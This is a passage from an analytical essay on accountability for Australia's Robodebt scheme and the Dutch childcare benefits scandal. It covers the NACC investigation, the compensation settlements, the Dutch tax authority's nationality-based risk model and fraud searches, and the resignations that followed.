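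Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a separate chapter and recommended that it stay sealed to avoid prejudicing later proceedings. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) lists four recipients of parts of the report: the Australian Public Service Commission, the NACC, the federal police and the president of the law society in the Australian Capital Territory. In *Robodebt Royal Commission Confidential Chapter*, Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, announced a plan to publish the chapter "at the first appropriate opportunity". The government released it only on 12 March 2026, a day after the NACC had finished. By then, no investigation arising from the Royal Commission had led to a prosecution. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that Michelle Rowland, Dreyfus's successor, told parliament on the day of the release that all the investigations were complete.

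### The disciplinary inquiry

In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the federal bureaucracy, published the results of its inquiry into the conduct of 16 current and former officials. It found that 12 of them had breached the public service code of conduct, 97 times in total.

The commission named only two of the 12, both former secretaries of Human Services. It attributed 12 breaches to Campbell, including failing to seek legal advice, failing to respond properly to public criticism, and creating a culture that prevented staff from raising problems. It attributed 13 to Renée Leon, who succeeded her in 2017. These included misrepresenting the department's legal position to the Ombudsman, and taking too long to tell ministers about the Solicitor-General's advice and to stop averaging. Leon disputed this, and pointed out that she had obtained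 the advice and ended the practice.

Comparing Campbell and Leon shows a difficulty with judging officials by their individual breaches. Campbell led the department when it created Robodebt and for more than two years of its operation. Leon took over a scheme already in operation and asked her chief counsel in 2018 whether it was lawful. Leon has the worse record by number of breaches, but that count doesn't reflect how serious each one was.

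Only four of the 12 still worked in the public service. Their penalties included reprimands, fines and demotions, but none lost their job. For those who had left, the available sanction was the finding itself, which the commission could publish and a future government employer could consider.

Campbell suffered the largest professional loss, but it came outside this process. When the Royal Commission reported, she had a defence department job that paid about A$900,000 a year, advising on the AUKUS submarine programme. The department suspended her without pay within days, and she resigned that month.

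### The anti-corruption investigation

The NACC opened on 1 July 2023 and received the six referrals five days later. In June 2024 it announced that it would not investigate them, because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and the disciplinary inquiry was already dealing with the five officials among the six people referred.

The decision led to hundreds of complaints, and the NACC's independent inspector looked into how the agency had made it. Paul Brereton, the commissioner in charge, had declared a conflict of interest over one of the six and left the decision to a deputy, but the inspector found that he had stayed too closely involved. In October 2024 she classed his handling of the conflict as "officer misconduct", a category that covers mistakes of law or fact as well as deliberate wrongdoing, and recommended that someone independent reconsider the referrals.

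Brereton appointed Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, who decided in February 2025 that all six cases deserved investigation. Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner who had not taken part in the original decision, led the inquiry, Operation Myrtleford, with Nettle as her chief adviser. They heard evidence from the six people under investigation and 33 other witnesses over 35 days and published their report on 11 March 2026.

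The NACC considered only whether each person's conduct was corrupt under its governing Act, whose definition covers dishonest performance of official duties and breaches of public trust. It decided this on the balance of probabilities and required stronger evidence for more serious allegations. The table lists its conclusions alongside the allegations in the sealed chapter.

| Person and position at the time | Royal Commission's allegation | NACC's conclusion |
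|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Did nothing to ensure that Cabinet knew about averaging | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly failed to advise in 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and overstated the case for it in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
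| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet, and hid the unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

The NACC found that Withnell engaged in corrupt conduct by deceiving Kimber and McBride. This finding was narrower than the allegation, because the NACC was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead Cabinet. It thought colleagues might have persuaded him that the scheme needed no legislation. The NACC accepted that the circumstances might lessen his moral culpability. The contributing factors it listed included a rushed timetable, pressure from Golightly, and his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law.

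Both Withnell and Wilson had retired, so no employer could discipline them. That left criminal charges, and the NACC considered two offences: dishonestly influencing a public official, which carried up to five years in prison, and knowingly giving false or misleading information, which carried up to 12 months. The NACC said both cases would have been suitable for prosecutors with enough admissible evidence, but that there was not enough.

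The NACC can compel a witness to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against that witness in a criminal trial. Withnell told the NACC that he had written the amendments that made it look as if there would be no averaging, and that he had always known there would be. Wilson admitted that she had probably left the 2014 advice out of the first reply to the Ombudsman. Prosecutors could have used what both had told the Royal Commission, but the NACC thought that a jury would have reasonable doubts without what they later admitted to it. An ordinary police investigation would not necessarily have done better, because a suspect can refuse to answer the police.

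Critics also objected that the NACC had questioned everyone in private. Its Act allows public hearings only in exceptional circumstances and when they are in the public interest. Kilgour decided that this case did not qualify, partly because publicity might prejudice a future trial or unfairly damage reputations. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion article in Independent Australia, argues that she had more discretion than she used. It cites New South Wales, where politicians such as Eddie Obeid went to prison after giving evidence at public corruption hearings. This example shows that public hearings need not ruin a prosecution, but not that they would have produced usable evidence here.

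Rhys Cauzzo took his own life in January 2017 while the department was pursuing him for a debt. His mother, Jenny Miller, said that nine years of campaigning had brought "no accountability, no justice, no nothing". Head (2026) quotes her in *Australian Robodebt coverup deepens*, a World Socialist Web Site article, and argues that everyone responsible got away with it. Head overlooks the demotions, the fines and Campbell's loss of her post, but these penalties are small beside the harm, and Head is right that no official or minister faced a criminal court.

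### Two findings about Scott Morrison

The Cabinet handbook requires ministers to take full responsibility for the accuracy of what they submit under their names. Morrison had read in February 2015 that the plan needed legislation, but in March he took a proposal to Cabinet that indicated it did not, without explaining the change. Royal Commissioner Holmes found that he had therefore failed in his ministerial responsibility to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the plan was lawful.

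In the sealed chapter, Holmes went further and asked whether he had known the document was misleading or had dishonestly avoided finding out. Canberra Daily reported this as a referral for "knowingly" allowing Cabinet to be misled, but Holmes had raised the possibility for investigation and had not made a finding.

The NACC was concerned with personal honesty and good faith. It accepted that Morrison may have been responsible to Cabinet under the convention of ministerial responsibility, but considered that convention irrelevant to corruption. A minister can fail in his responsibility without being dishonest, so in principle both bodies could be right.

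Holmes and the NACC also disagreed about what Morrison would have been told if he had asked about the change. Holmes thought that if he had asked Wilson, he would have learned that Human Services had supposedly given up averaging. The NACC thought he would have asked the secretary of his department, who would have consulted Wilson and, through her, Kimber. The answer would have been that the department now understood the scheme better and was satisfied that it was lawful. The NACC thought he could hardly have been at fault for accepting this.

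The NACC also gave weight to how the committee worked. The proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio that year. Ministers met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and relied mainly on Department of Finance summaries. Morrison was not a lawyer, and the secretaries of both departments had vouched for the document. He testified that he had not seen an inconsistency between it and the February briefing, and the NACC believed him.

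This is a plausible account of a busy minister, but it is awkward for the human responsibility norm. If a minister may rely on officials who have vouched for a proposal, and those officials have honestly persuaded one another that it is lawful, nobody may be personally to blame for an unlawful scheme. The NACC also argues that an experienced politician who suspected anything would have spoken up for fear of exposure. That argument is weaker, because it would apply to almost any minister accused of hiding something.

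In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the report as a rejection of a "false political narrative". He expressed sympathy for the victims, blamed officials for giving ministers inaccurate advice, and said that the scheme had been the department's idea and had started after he left the portfolio. The NACC's evidence largely supports him on where the idea came from. It is less clear that the scheme started after he left, because officers began averaging income routinely in July 2015 and he remained Minister for Social Services until that September, although Human Services had its own minister.

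Morrison also overstated the NACC's findings on one point. The Royal Commission had rejected as untrue his evidence that officials told him averaging was an established practice when recipients did not respond. He wrote that the NACC's findings "demonstrate that my evidence was not untrue". The NACC found that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, but it expressly left open whether anyone had told Morrison about it before the Cabinet decision.

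The NACC made no recommendations of its own but relied on the Royal Commission's, including those requiring independent legal advice on budget proposals and those setting rules for how departments deal with the Ombudsman. In February 2026, the prime minister's department told the NACC that the government had implemented both sets. These recommendations address the two deceptions fairly directly, although officials must still be willing to pass on advice their superiors do not want.

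### The second settlement

The first settlement had not taken account of evidence the Royal Commission later uncovered, including the attempts to mislead investigators. Gordon Legal, the firm behind the class action, appealed against the settlement in September 2024 in light of that evidence, and a year later the government agreed to settle again. Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, announced A$475 million in compensation and blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the previous government.

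Justice Jonathan Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government will also pay A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the scheme, bringing the maximum total to A$548.5 million. The two settlements provide A$587 million in compensation, and the second is the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

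The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts add up to about that amount, so most of it is money that the government never had a right to and either returned or stopped demanding.

About 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, which averages A$3,800 each. The government had asserted unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people who did not register would receive nothing. Registration deadlines are normal in class actions, but this one probably excluded some of the people Robodebt had harmed most, since many of them had already missed or avoided letters from the same agency.

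Beach thanked Miller and Kath Madgwick, another mother whose son had died by suicide after receiving a Robodebt notice, for telling the court about their experiences. He criticised officials who had been insulated from the consequences of their actions. The Commonwealth pays the whole settlement, so those officials remain insulated. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment of their losses will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

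## How the Dutch tax authority selected and penalised parents

The Dutch childcare benefit dates from 2005 and covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The amount depends on things parents cannot know for certain in advance, such as their income and the hours of care they will use, so they apply with estimates. The benefits branch of the tax authority starts paying within eight weeks, before it has had time to check the estimates. After the year ends, it calculates the correct amount and reclaims any excess.

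Paying benefits first and checking claims later was a political choice. It means families have the money when the childcare bill arrives, but a mistake that nobody notices for a year becomes a debt. It also leaves the system open to abuse. At about the time the tax authority was building its risk model, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. The affair, known as the "Bulgarian fraud", pushed the tax authority to focus more on fighting fraud.

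The tax authority selected and penalised parents through three separate practices, which popular accounts tend to merge. The risk classification model selected individual applications for checking. Fraud teams investigated childcare agencies and then the parents who used them. Officials also interpreted the repayment rules so strictly that a parent who was slightly short on one payment could lose a whole year's benefit. They applied this interpretation regardless of how a case had come to their attention, so any check could lead to a large debt.

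### The risk classification model

The tax authority ran the model once a month from April 2013 to November 2019, shortly before paying the benefits. The model scored applications for childcare benefit and, separately, for rent benefit. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary then responsible, described how it worked in a Ministry of Finance letter to parliament in November 2021. The tax authority used it only while an award was still provisional, and the stated aim was to catch errors before they led to large repayments.

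In 2013 staff drew up a list of possible risk indicators and tested them against the past applications used to build the model. For childcare benefit, the indicators included the type of care, the distance between home and the childcare address, the family's income, any benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner, and the number of children. The model identified the value at which correct and incorrect applications began to differ. For example, errors might be more common when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home. The clearer the difference, the more weight the indicator received. A value that was typical of correct applications lowered the risk score.

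In the model's training examples, an "incorrect" application was one that an official had found incorrect, and officials were applying very strict rules. The parent's own contribution to the childcare bill often carried a lot of weight in the model, because officials had found more errors among parents who contributed little. Most of these parents had low incomes, since the benefit covers more of the costs for poorer families. The model therefore concentrated on poorer families without needing an instruction to do so.

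The tax authority updated the model with new examples, including applications that the model had selected. This can reinforce a bias. If officials mostly check the kind of parent the model already rates as high-risk, they will find most errors among those parents, and the next version will rate them as high-risk too. The tax authority also added randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced the effect. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model had no statistical correction for bias.

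Each application received a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. The number of high-scoring applications officials reviewed each month depended on how many staff were available, and so did a parent's chance of being checked. One employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that reviewers received the 100 highest-scoring applications, but the totals for 2014 to 2019 average over 350 childcare reviews a month.

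The tax authority stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. Managers withdrew the model permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with the GDPR. They had not adequately described its privacy risks in a data protection impact assessment, which an organisation is supposed to complete before it starts risky processing. They approved the assessment in March 2021, eight months after abandoning the model.

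### What happened to a selected parent

By the Ministerie van Financiën's account, selection by the algorithm did not in itself cut off anyone who was already receiving the benefit. If a parent who received it had reported a change, the tax authority kept paying the old amount and held back only the increase. A new applicant had to wait for the first payment, sometimes for several months, and van Huffelen acknowledged that this could cause financial difficulty. This account comes from the tax authority's own ministry, but the data protection authority's report describes the procedure in much the same way. It differs from the common account that an algorithm stopped people's benefits. Amnesty International, for example, wrote that parents whom the system selected had their benefits suspended.

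The reviewing official did not even see the score. The official compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong.

*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official count published in January 2024, gives the results of 26,054 childcare reviews between 2014 and 2019. The benefit stopped in 39 per cent of reviews, fell in 24 per cent, stayed the same in 30 per cent and rose in 7 per cent. The average benefit before review was €9,971 a year, and the average change was a reduction of €4,488.

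More than a third of the reviews left the parent no worse off, so officials were not routinely approving the model's selections. Hiding the score from them may have helped, because they could not defer to a number they had not seen. But many parents lost the benefit over paperwork, so the high rate of reductions does not show that the model was good at finding people who were not entitled to it. Officials asked for documents in 18,306 cases and received none in 7,946. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases where the benefit stopped, they had sent one request and no reminder. Van Huffelen admitted that the tax authority sometimes failed to record documents properly or lost them, and then wrongly corrected the benefit. As in Robodebt, the government treated missing evidence as a reason to take money from people, although here an official made each decision.

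The benefits service later examined whether its staff had been harsher with parents selected by the model. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks. Employees who had not worked on the model's cases went through the files, and two professors reviewed the method and results. For childcare, the comparison group was parents whom the tax authority had checked because they received large amounts. When parents did not fully answer a request for documents, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases selected by the model and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. Officials also telephoned more often in the model's cases. The study found no sign that officials had treated parents selected by the model more harshly than others.

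The childcare half of the study is more informative because the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. It suggests that officials were strict with everyone they checked, which reflects poorly on the tax authority. This result does not rule out problems with the model, which still influenced who was checked. The researchers chose not to assess whether the model had been right to select each application.

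In ordinary cases, the tax authority's main benefits software calculated, awarded and reclaimed money under fixed rules, without any human involvement. This makes it a closer counterpart to Robodebt than the risk model, which did not make these decisions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepted this as lawful. Dutch law allows public bodies to make fully automated decisions if they do not involve profiling and there are suitable safeguards, and parents could object and appeal.

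The regulator also held that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to the model's selections, because an official reviewed each one, even though the official could not see which indicators had raised the score.

### Dutch nationality as a risk indicator

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch, whereas someone with only Swedish nationality did not. Lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, but not enough to make it high without other indicators. Van Huffelen said the indicator was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in officials' experience, applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes found the application difficult and made more mistakes.

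Nationality has some bearing on the right to the benefit, because foreign citizens must be living in the Netherlands lawfully. For EU citizens this means registering with a municipality, and for most others it means holding a valid residence permit. A German registered in Utrecht had the same right to the benefit as a Dutch neighbour, but the indicator still raised the German's score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the tax authority could have combined nationality with registration and residence status, which would have predicted entitlement more accurately and relied less on nationality.

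The deputy national ombudsman had questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the tax authority's explanation, he accepted that the rules were not discriminatory in design but warned that they could be in practice. The tax authority dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because the model had processed so many correct applications from people without Dutch nationality that the indicator no longer helped to predict errors. It removed the indicator from the rent model after April 2019.

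Removing one indicator would not necessarily have removed the pattern, because others can act as substitutes. An official analysis in 2022 found that an indicator labelled "leeftijd-BSN" ("age–citizen service number") also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected for review were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. A separate examination of the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications found uncomfortably many city residents, single parents and households with incomes below €20,000. Van Huffelen thought population differences partly explained this, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but she could not rule out bias in the model or its use.

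### Investigations of whole childcare agencies

The group investigations began with a suspicion about a business. In 2013 several branches of the tax authority set up a joint team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to pursue "facilitators", people who organise benefit fraud for others. It often investigated childcare agencies, including those that arrange care by childminders in private homes. Tips came from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax authority. A childminder's timesheets might not add up, or someone might have logged in to several parents' accounts in quick succession from the same internet address.

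Staff then looked up the parents who used the agency and gathered data about their incomes, children, benefits and bank accounts. From 2014 they summarised these data in a document called a quick scan. Colleagues discussed it at a fortnightly meeting and decided what to do next, for example whether to demand the parents' childcare contracts. They had no fixed policy for this and relied mainly on experience.

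Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen's *Aanvullende Analyse CAF zaken* (2020), from the body that runs the compensation programme, separates the investigation of a childcare agency from the later assessment of each parent's entitlement. Both stages matter in deciding whether officials treated a group of parents with prejudice. A well-founded tip about an agency could still be poor evidence against a particular parent, who might have paid the bills honestly and known nothing about the agency's records.

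The risk classification model played only a small part in the group investigations, which were mostly the work of people who chose what to search for. The tax authority told the regulator that CAF did not use the model to choose cases, although staff sometimes looked up the scores of parents already involved in a case. In 2023, PwC examined the wider use of the scores and found that sharing them with joint teams had not directly led the tax authority to reduce or stop anyone's benefits.

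Some of those searches concerned nationality. In July 2013 an official requested a monthly overview of all applicants by nationality, to see whether any group had become unusually active. The quick scans also listed the nationalities of an agency's customers. The tax authority said that a group from the same background might be a sign of organised abuse. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no evidence that this information had ever been useful in a fraud investigation.

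In two cases in 2014, staff requested data on everyone of a particular nationality. The first began with false tax deductions for charitable gifts. Between 120 and 150 people had filed tax returns from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, and investigators suspected that someone was exploiting the filers. The benefits branch then retrieved the records of people with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for benefits since the start of 2013, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. The regulator could not establish why a tip about at most 150 people had led to such a large search. A quick scan of the records showed no clear link between nationality and abuse.

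The second case began when two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud investigation became active again. Staff retrieved the records of 363 Bulgarian applicants for childcare benefit, classed 246 as risky and decided to send them letters. In early 2018 an employee questioned whether nationality added anything to the quick scans, and staff stopped including it that April. Managers ended the underlying searches only in June 2019.

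### All-or-nothing recovery

Parents had to pay their own share of the childcare bill and be able to prove it. Amnesty International reports that a late or incomplete payment of that share, or a missing signature on the childcare contract, could have severe consequences. Under the strict reading of the rules, a parent who had not met every condition had no right to any benefit for that year. A check would have done much less damage if the tax authority had reclaimed only the part of the benefit that was in doubt.

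Suppose that a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 90 per cent. The state pays €9,000 and the parent owes €1,000, but she pays only €900. The two readings give very different results:

- Strict reading: she has not paid her full share, so she is entitled to nothing and must repay €9,000.
- Proportional reading: €9,900 has gone to childcare, and 90 per cent of that is €8,910. She must repay €90.

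A parent who falls €100 short therefore owes either €90 or, under the strict reading, €9,000. She cannot repay the €9,000 from the benefit itself, because that money has already gone to the childcare provider. The strict reading was also harder on people with low incomes. A better-off parent whose benefit covered only 30 per cent of the same costs would have to repay €3,000 for the same shortfall.

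Between 2014 and 2019, the model selected childcare benefit applications from 20,022 people for review. Of these people, 5,509 also had their benefit changed for the year before or after the one under review.

The country's highest administrative court accepted the strict reading at first and later abandoned it. Until then, a parent could appeal, have an independent judge consider her case and still owe the full amount, whereas Robodebt recipients who appealed could win. Dutch parents could also reach a human decision-maker who had the power to help but believed that the law did not allow it. In a December 2021 letter quoted in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the government conceded that with hindsight it had applied the law too strictly.

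Van Huffelen wrote that the risk model was meant to prevent large repayments, but that the checks often caused them because a small error could have large consequences. The same selections might have helped parents under a proportional rule. An official could have noticed the missing €100 in March, phoned the parent and settled the matter.

The tax authority also had a financial reason to be strict. According to Amnesty International, it had to show that its anti-fraud work was efficient by recovering enough money to cover the cost. Amnesty argues that this encouraged officials to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was correct. Under the strict reading, the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a minor mistake and count it towards the amount it had to recover.

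### The intent label and the fraud blacklist

Repaid in instalments over two years, the €9,000 debt in the example would come to €375 a month, which some people could manage. But officials could give a parent the label "intent or gross negligence" (opzet/grove schuld), meaning they believed the parent had broken the rules deliberately or very carelessly. A parent with this label could not get a payment plan and had to pay the whole debt at once.

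The label therefore meant that a judgement about someone's honesty determined how quickly they had to pay. It was also far more common than a formal penalty. Of the 20,022 people whose childcare applications the model selected, 2,023 received the label at some point after the review, while 92 received a fine, according to the *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. These figures suggest that the tax authority treated many people as dishonest without formally punishing them, although they do not show that the review was the reason for the label in each case.

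The strict reading and the label together could ruin a family. Parents lost their homes because they could not pay the rent or mortgage, and Amnesty International also lists unemployment, mental illness and divorce among the consequences.

The tax authority also kept a fraud blacklist called FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening). Unlike the model's scores, which were recalculated every month, a suspicion on a blacklist stays on file until someone removes it. Benefits officials could also flag a parent's file so that a colleague would check later changes by hand, and after the review they put 521 of the people selected by the childcare model on a supervision list.

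### How many victims came through the model

The number of parents the model harmed is unknown, but official counts narrow the range. By January 2024, the compensation programme had recognised 4,451 of the 20,022 selected childcare applicants (22 per cent) as victims, some only provisionally. That number equals about 10 per cent of the 43,753 parents recognised by the end of 2025, although the programme may have recognised more of the selected applicants after January 2024.

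Even if every selected applicant had been a victim, they would make up less than half of those 43,753 parents. So the model's childcare selections in those six years did not include most recognised victims. The count leaves out 2013, the model's first year, because the records are incomplete, but only a very large number of selections that year would change this conclusion.

The model selected 4,451 of the recognised victims, but it is not known how many of them were harmed as a result. One parent might have lost nothing in a 2016 review, then lost a year's benefit when a fraud team investigated her childcare agency. Another might have lost everything because the model selected her. The recognised victims whom the model never selected must have come to officials' attention in other ways, such as through the group investigations, the tax authority's other checks or the settlement after the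 end of the year. It is also not known how many were identified in each of these ways.

### The findings on discrimination

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens began its investigation after a tip in April 2017. Its report of July 2020 found three uses of nationality data unlawful because the tax authority did not need them for its work: the indicator in the risk model, the searches in fraud investigations, and the storage of Dutch citizens' other nationalities. The tax authority should have stopped storing other nationalities in January 2014, when the population register stopped recording them. Six years later it still held this information for 110,000 people, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit.

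The regulator also found the risk indicator and the fraud searches discriminatory. Unequal treatment of people in comparable situations is discriminatory unless it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Preventing incorrect payments was a legitimate aim, but the regulator found that treating people differently by nationality was disproportionate to it. In a December 2021 letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, Van Huffelen reminded parliament that she had accepted the report's conclusions.

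The regulator did not find racial discrimination, because it could not establish that the tax authority had intended to distinguish people by race or ethnicity, or that it could have foreseen such an effect. Amnesty International relied partly on the same report but concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling. It argued that anyone who uses nationality to look for possible fraud must assume that some nationalities are more prone to it, and that this assumption attributes the conduct of a few people to everyone who shares their background.

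Amnesty's argument fits the fraud searches better than the model. The model's indicator treated a Swede and a Ghanaian alike and did not affect Dutch citizens from ethnic minorities, whereas the 2014 searches, which officials ordered, singled out Ghanaians and Bulgarians. Amnesty's case against the model is stronger if the model is judged by its effect, because the indicator increased suspicion of people who were already more likely to be poor and to belong to a minority. Amnesty called for a ban on self-learning algorithms in government decisions with legal effects, which would have ruled out the model but not the searches.

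The tax authority had obstructed the investigation. In July 2017 it told the regulator that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The regulator learned otherwise from documents the tax authority had sent to the national ombudsman. In April 2019 its inspectors visited the benefits branch, questioned the director and looked at the software. The director acknowledged that the earlier statements had been wrong or incomplete, and a record on the screen showed a person with both Dutch and Turkish nationality. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the regulator, said the tax authority had misled it several times. Officials had also misled the Australian Ombudsman, but the Dutch inspectors did better, partly because they could examine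 the system instead of relying on the tax authority's description of it.

In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. Wolfsen considered the violations especially serious because people cannot choose whether to deal with the government. The minister of finance was legally responsible for the data, but the fine came out of public money.

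## Who answered for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A parent who lost her childcare benefit usually knew that officials had rejected her documents, but not that they had treated hundreds of other families at the same childcare agency the same way. The affair came out because a few people who could compare cases kept asking about them.

### How the affair came out

Eva González Pérez was a lawyer whose husband ran Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The tax authority's CAF fraud team investigated the agency under the name CAF 11, and in 2014 officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, many of them with a migrant background. Parents came to González Pérez with what looked like separate disputes over paperwork. When she compared their files, she saw that officials had acted against a whole group at once. She went to court for the parents and complained to the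 national ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen. In August 2017 he published a report on 232 of the families, in which he called the tax authority's approach disproportionately harsh.

Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax authority's benefits branch, had already reached much the same conclusion. In a March 2017 memo, she wrote that the authority had acted reprehensibly in the CAF 11 case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in the autumn of 2020. Palmen has been the state secretary responsible for the compensation programme since December 2024.

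Australian officials also set aside correct legal advice, but they received it before Robodebt began, while Palmen gave hers after the authority had ruined some of the families. If her superiors had accepted her advice, the remedy would have started almost three years earlier, and for a few hundred families instead of tens of thousands.

In parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pursued the matter through long series of written questions. Leijten belonged to the opposition Socialist Party, while Omtzigt was a Christian Democrat questioning a government that included his own party from October 2017. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained internal documents and published them from 2018. The MPs used the journalists' articles to ask new questions, and the answers often turned out to be incomplete.

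In 2019 Menno Snel, the state secretary for finance, appointed a committee under Piet Hein Donner, a former minister of justice. That November the committee reported that the tax authority had treated the CAF 11 parents with "institutional bias", meaning officials had assumed from the start that the group was fraudulent and had organised their work accordingly. Institutional bias later became a legal ground for compensation, and much of the present dispute about wrong payments concerns that ground.

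Many parents mainly wanted to read their own files, but the Dutch state has been slow to explain its decisions, even while paying compensation for them. In a March 2026 debate about parents who still could not get their files, *Tweede Kamer's Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt (2026)*, the Socialist MP Jimmy Dijk recalled that parents had gone to the tax authority to ask for their files on 11 November 2019, and that Snel had promised to provide them within a month. Some parents received files that December, but officials had blacked out page after page.

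### The 2020 parliamentary report

In July 2020 the House of Representatives set up a committee of its own members under Chris van Dam, a Christian Democrat and former public prosecutor. It had to establish what ministers knew about the treatment of parents and what they did about it. The committee used a parliamentary interrogation, which is shorter and narrower than a full inquiry but also questions witnesses in public and under oath.

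The hearings took place over two weeks in November 2020. The witnesses included Palmen, senior officials from the tax authority and the two ministries involved, and the politicians who had held the relevant posts. Mark Rutte, prime minister since 2010, also testified. He had chaired a ministerial committee on fraud that the cabinet set up in 2013 after the Bulgarian affair.

As in Australia, two ministries had shared the work. Social Affairs was responsible for the law on childcare benefit and Finance for carrying it out. Politicians from Social Affairs could say they had not run the benefits branch, and those from Finance could say they had not written the law. Several witnesses testified that they had never received crucial information. This may well have been true, but if nobody told a minister, the failure still lay within the organisation he was in charge of.

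The committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") on 17 December 2020. It concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised all three branches of government:

- Ministers and officials had pursued parents as a group, had done too little with years of warnings, and had given parliament, the courts and the press incomplete information.
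- Parliament had passed benefit laws that left too little room for individual circumstances, at a time when MPs themselves were demanding tougher action on fraud.
- The administrative courts had for years helped to sustain the all-or-nothing recovery of benefits, although the law did not require it.

The criticism of the judges was unusual, because Dutch politicians rarely comment on court rulings. The country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, had abandoned the strict reading in October 2019. It later examined its own role and apologised. Judges are appointed for life and parliament cannot dismiss them over their rulings, so an apology and a change in the case law were probably the most anyone could expect.

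The finding that every branch of government failed seems accurate, but made it harder to say who should bear the consequences. The committee blamed institutions more than individuals and left the political conclusions to parliament.

### The resignations and the 2021 election

Snel had already resigned on 18 December 2019, at the start of another debate on the affair, because he no longer had enough support in the House. He had taken office in October 2017, three years after the tax authority stopped the CAF 11 parents' benefits. Parliament objected mainly to how he had handled the aftermath, including the slow and incomplete answers.

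His predecessor, Eric Wiebes, was in charge of the tax authority from 2014 to 2017, and by 2020 he was minister of economic affairs. Frans Weekers held the post before Wiebes, and the authority introduced the risk model and set up the CAF team during his term. Weekers resigned in January 2014 over a different problem, the tax authority's late payment of some benefits.

After the committee's report, pressure grew first on Lodewijk Asscher. He had been minister of social affairs from 2012 to 2017 and was about to lead the Labour Party, by then in opposition, into the next election. He said he had not known the tax authority was wrongly hunting down families. On 14 January 2021 he withdrew as party leader and lead candidate.

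The cabinet resigned the next day, before the House could debate the report. Wiebes left office at once. The other ministers stayed on as caretakers, as is normal in the Netherlands after a cabinet resigns, and kept governing through the pandemic.

The general election was already due in March. Rutte led the liberal-conservative VVD, which won 34 of the 150 seats, one more than in 2017. The Socialist Party fell from 14 seats to 9, despite Leijten's work on the affair. Omtzigt's Christian Democrats lost seats too, although more than 340,000 people voted for him personally. After a record 299 days of negotiations, the same four parties formed another government in January 2022, again with Rutte as prime minister.

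A supporter of the human responsibility norm can point out that the whole cabinet resigned over decisions that almost none of its members had made or seen, which is ministerial responsibility in its strongest form. Wiebes and Asscher also left national politics.

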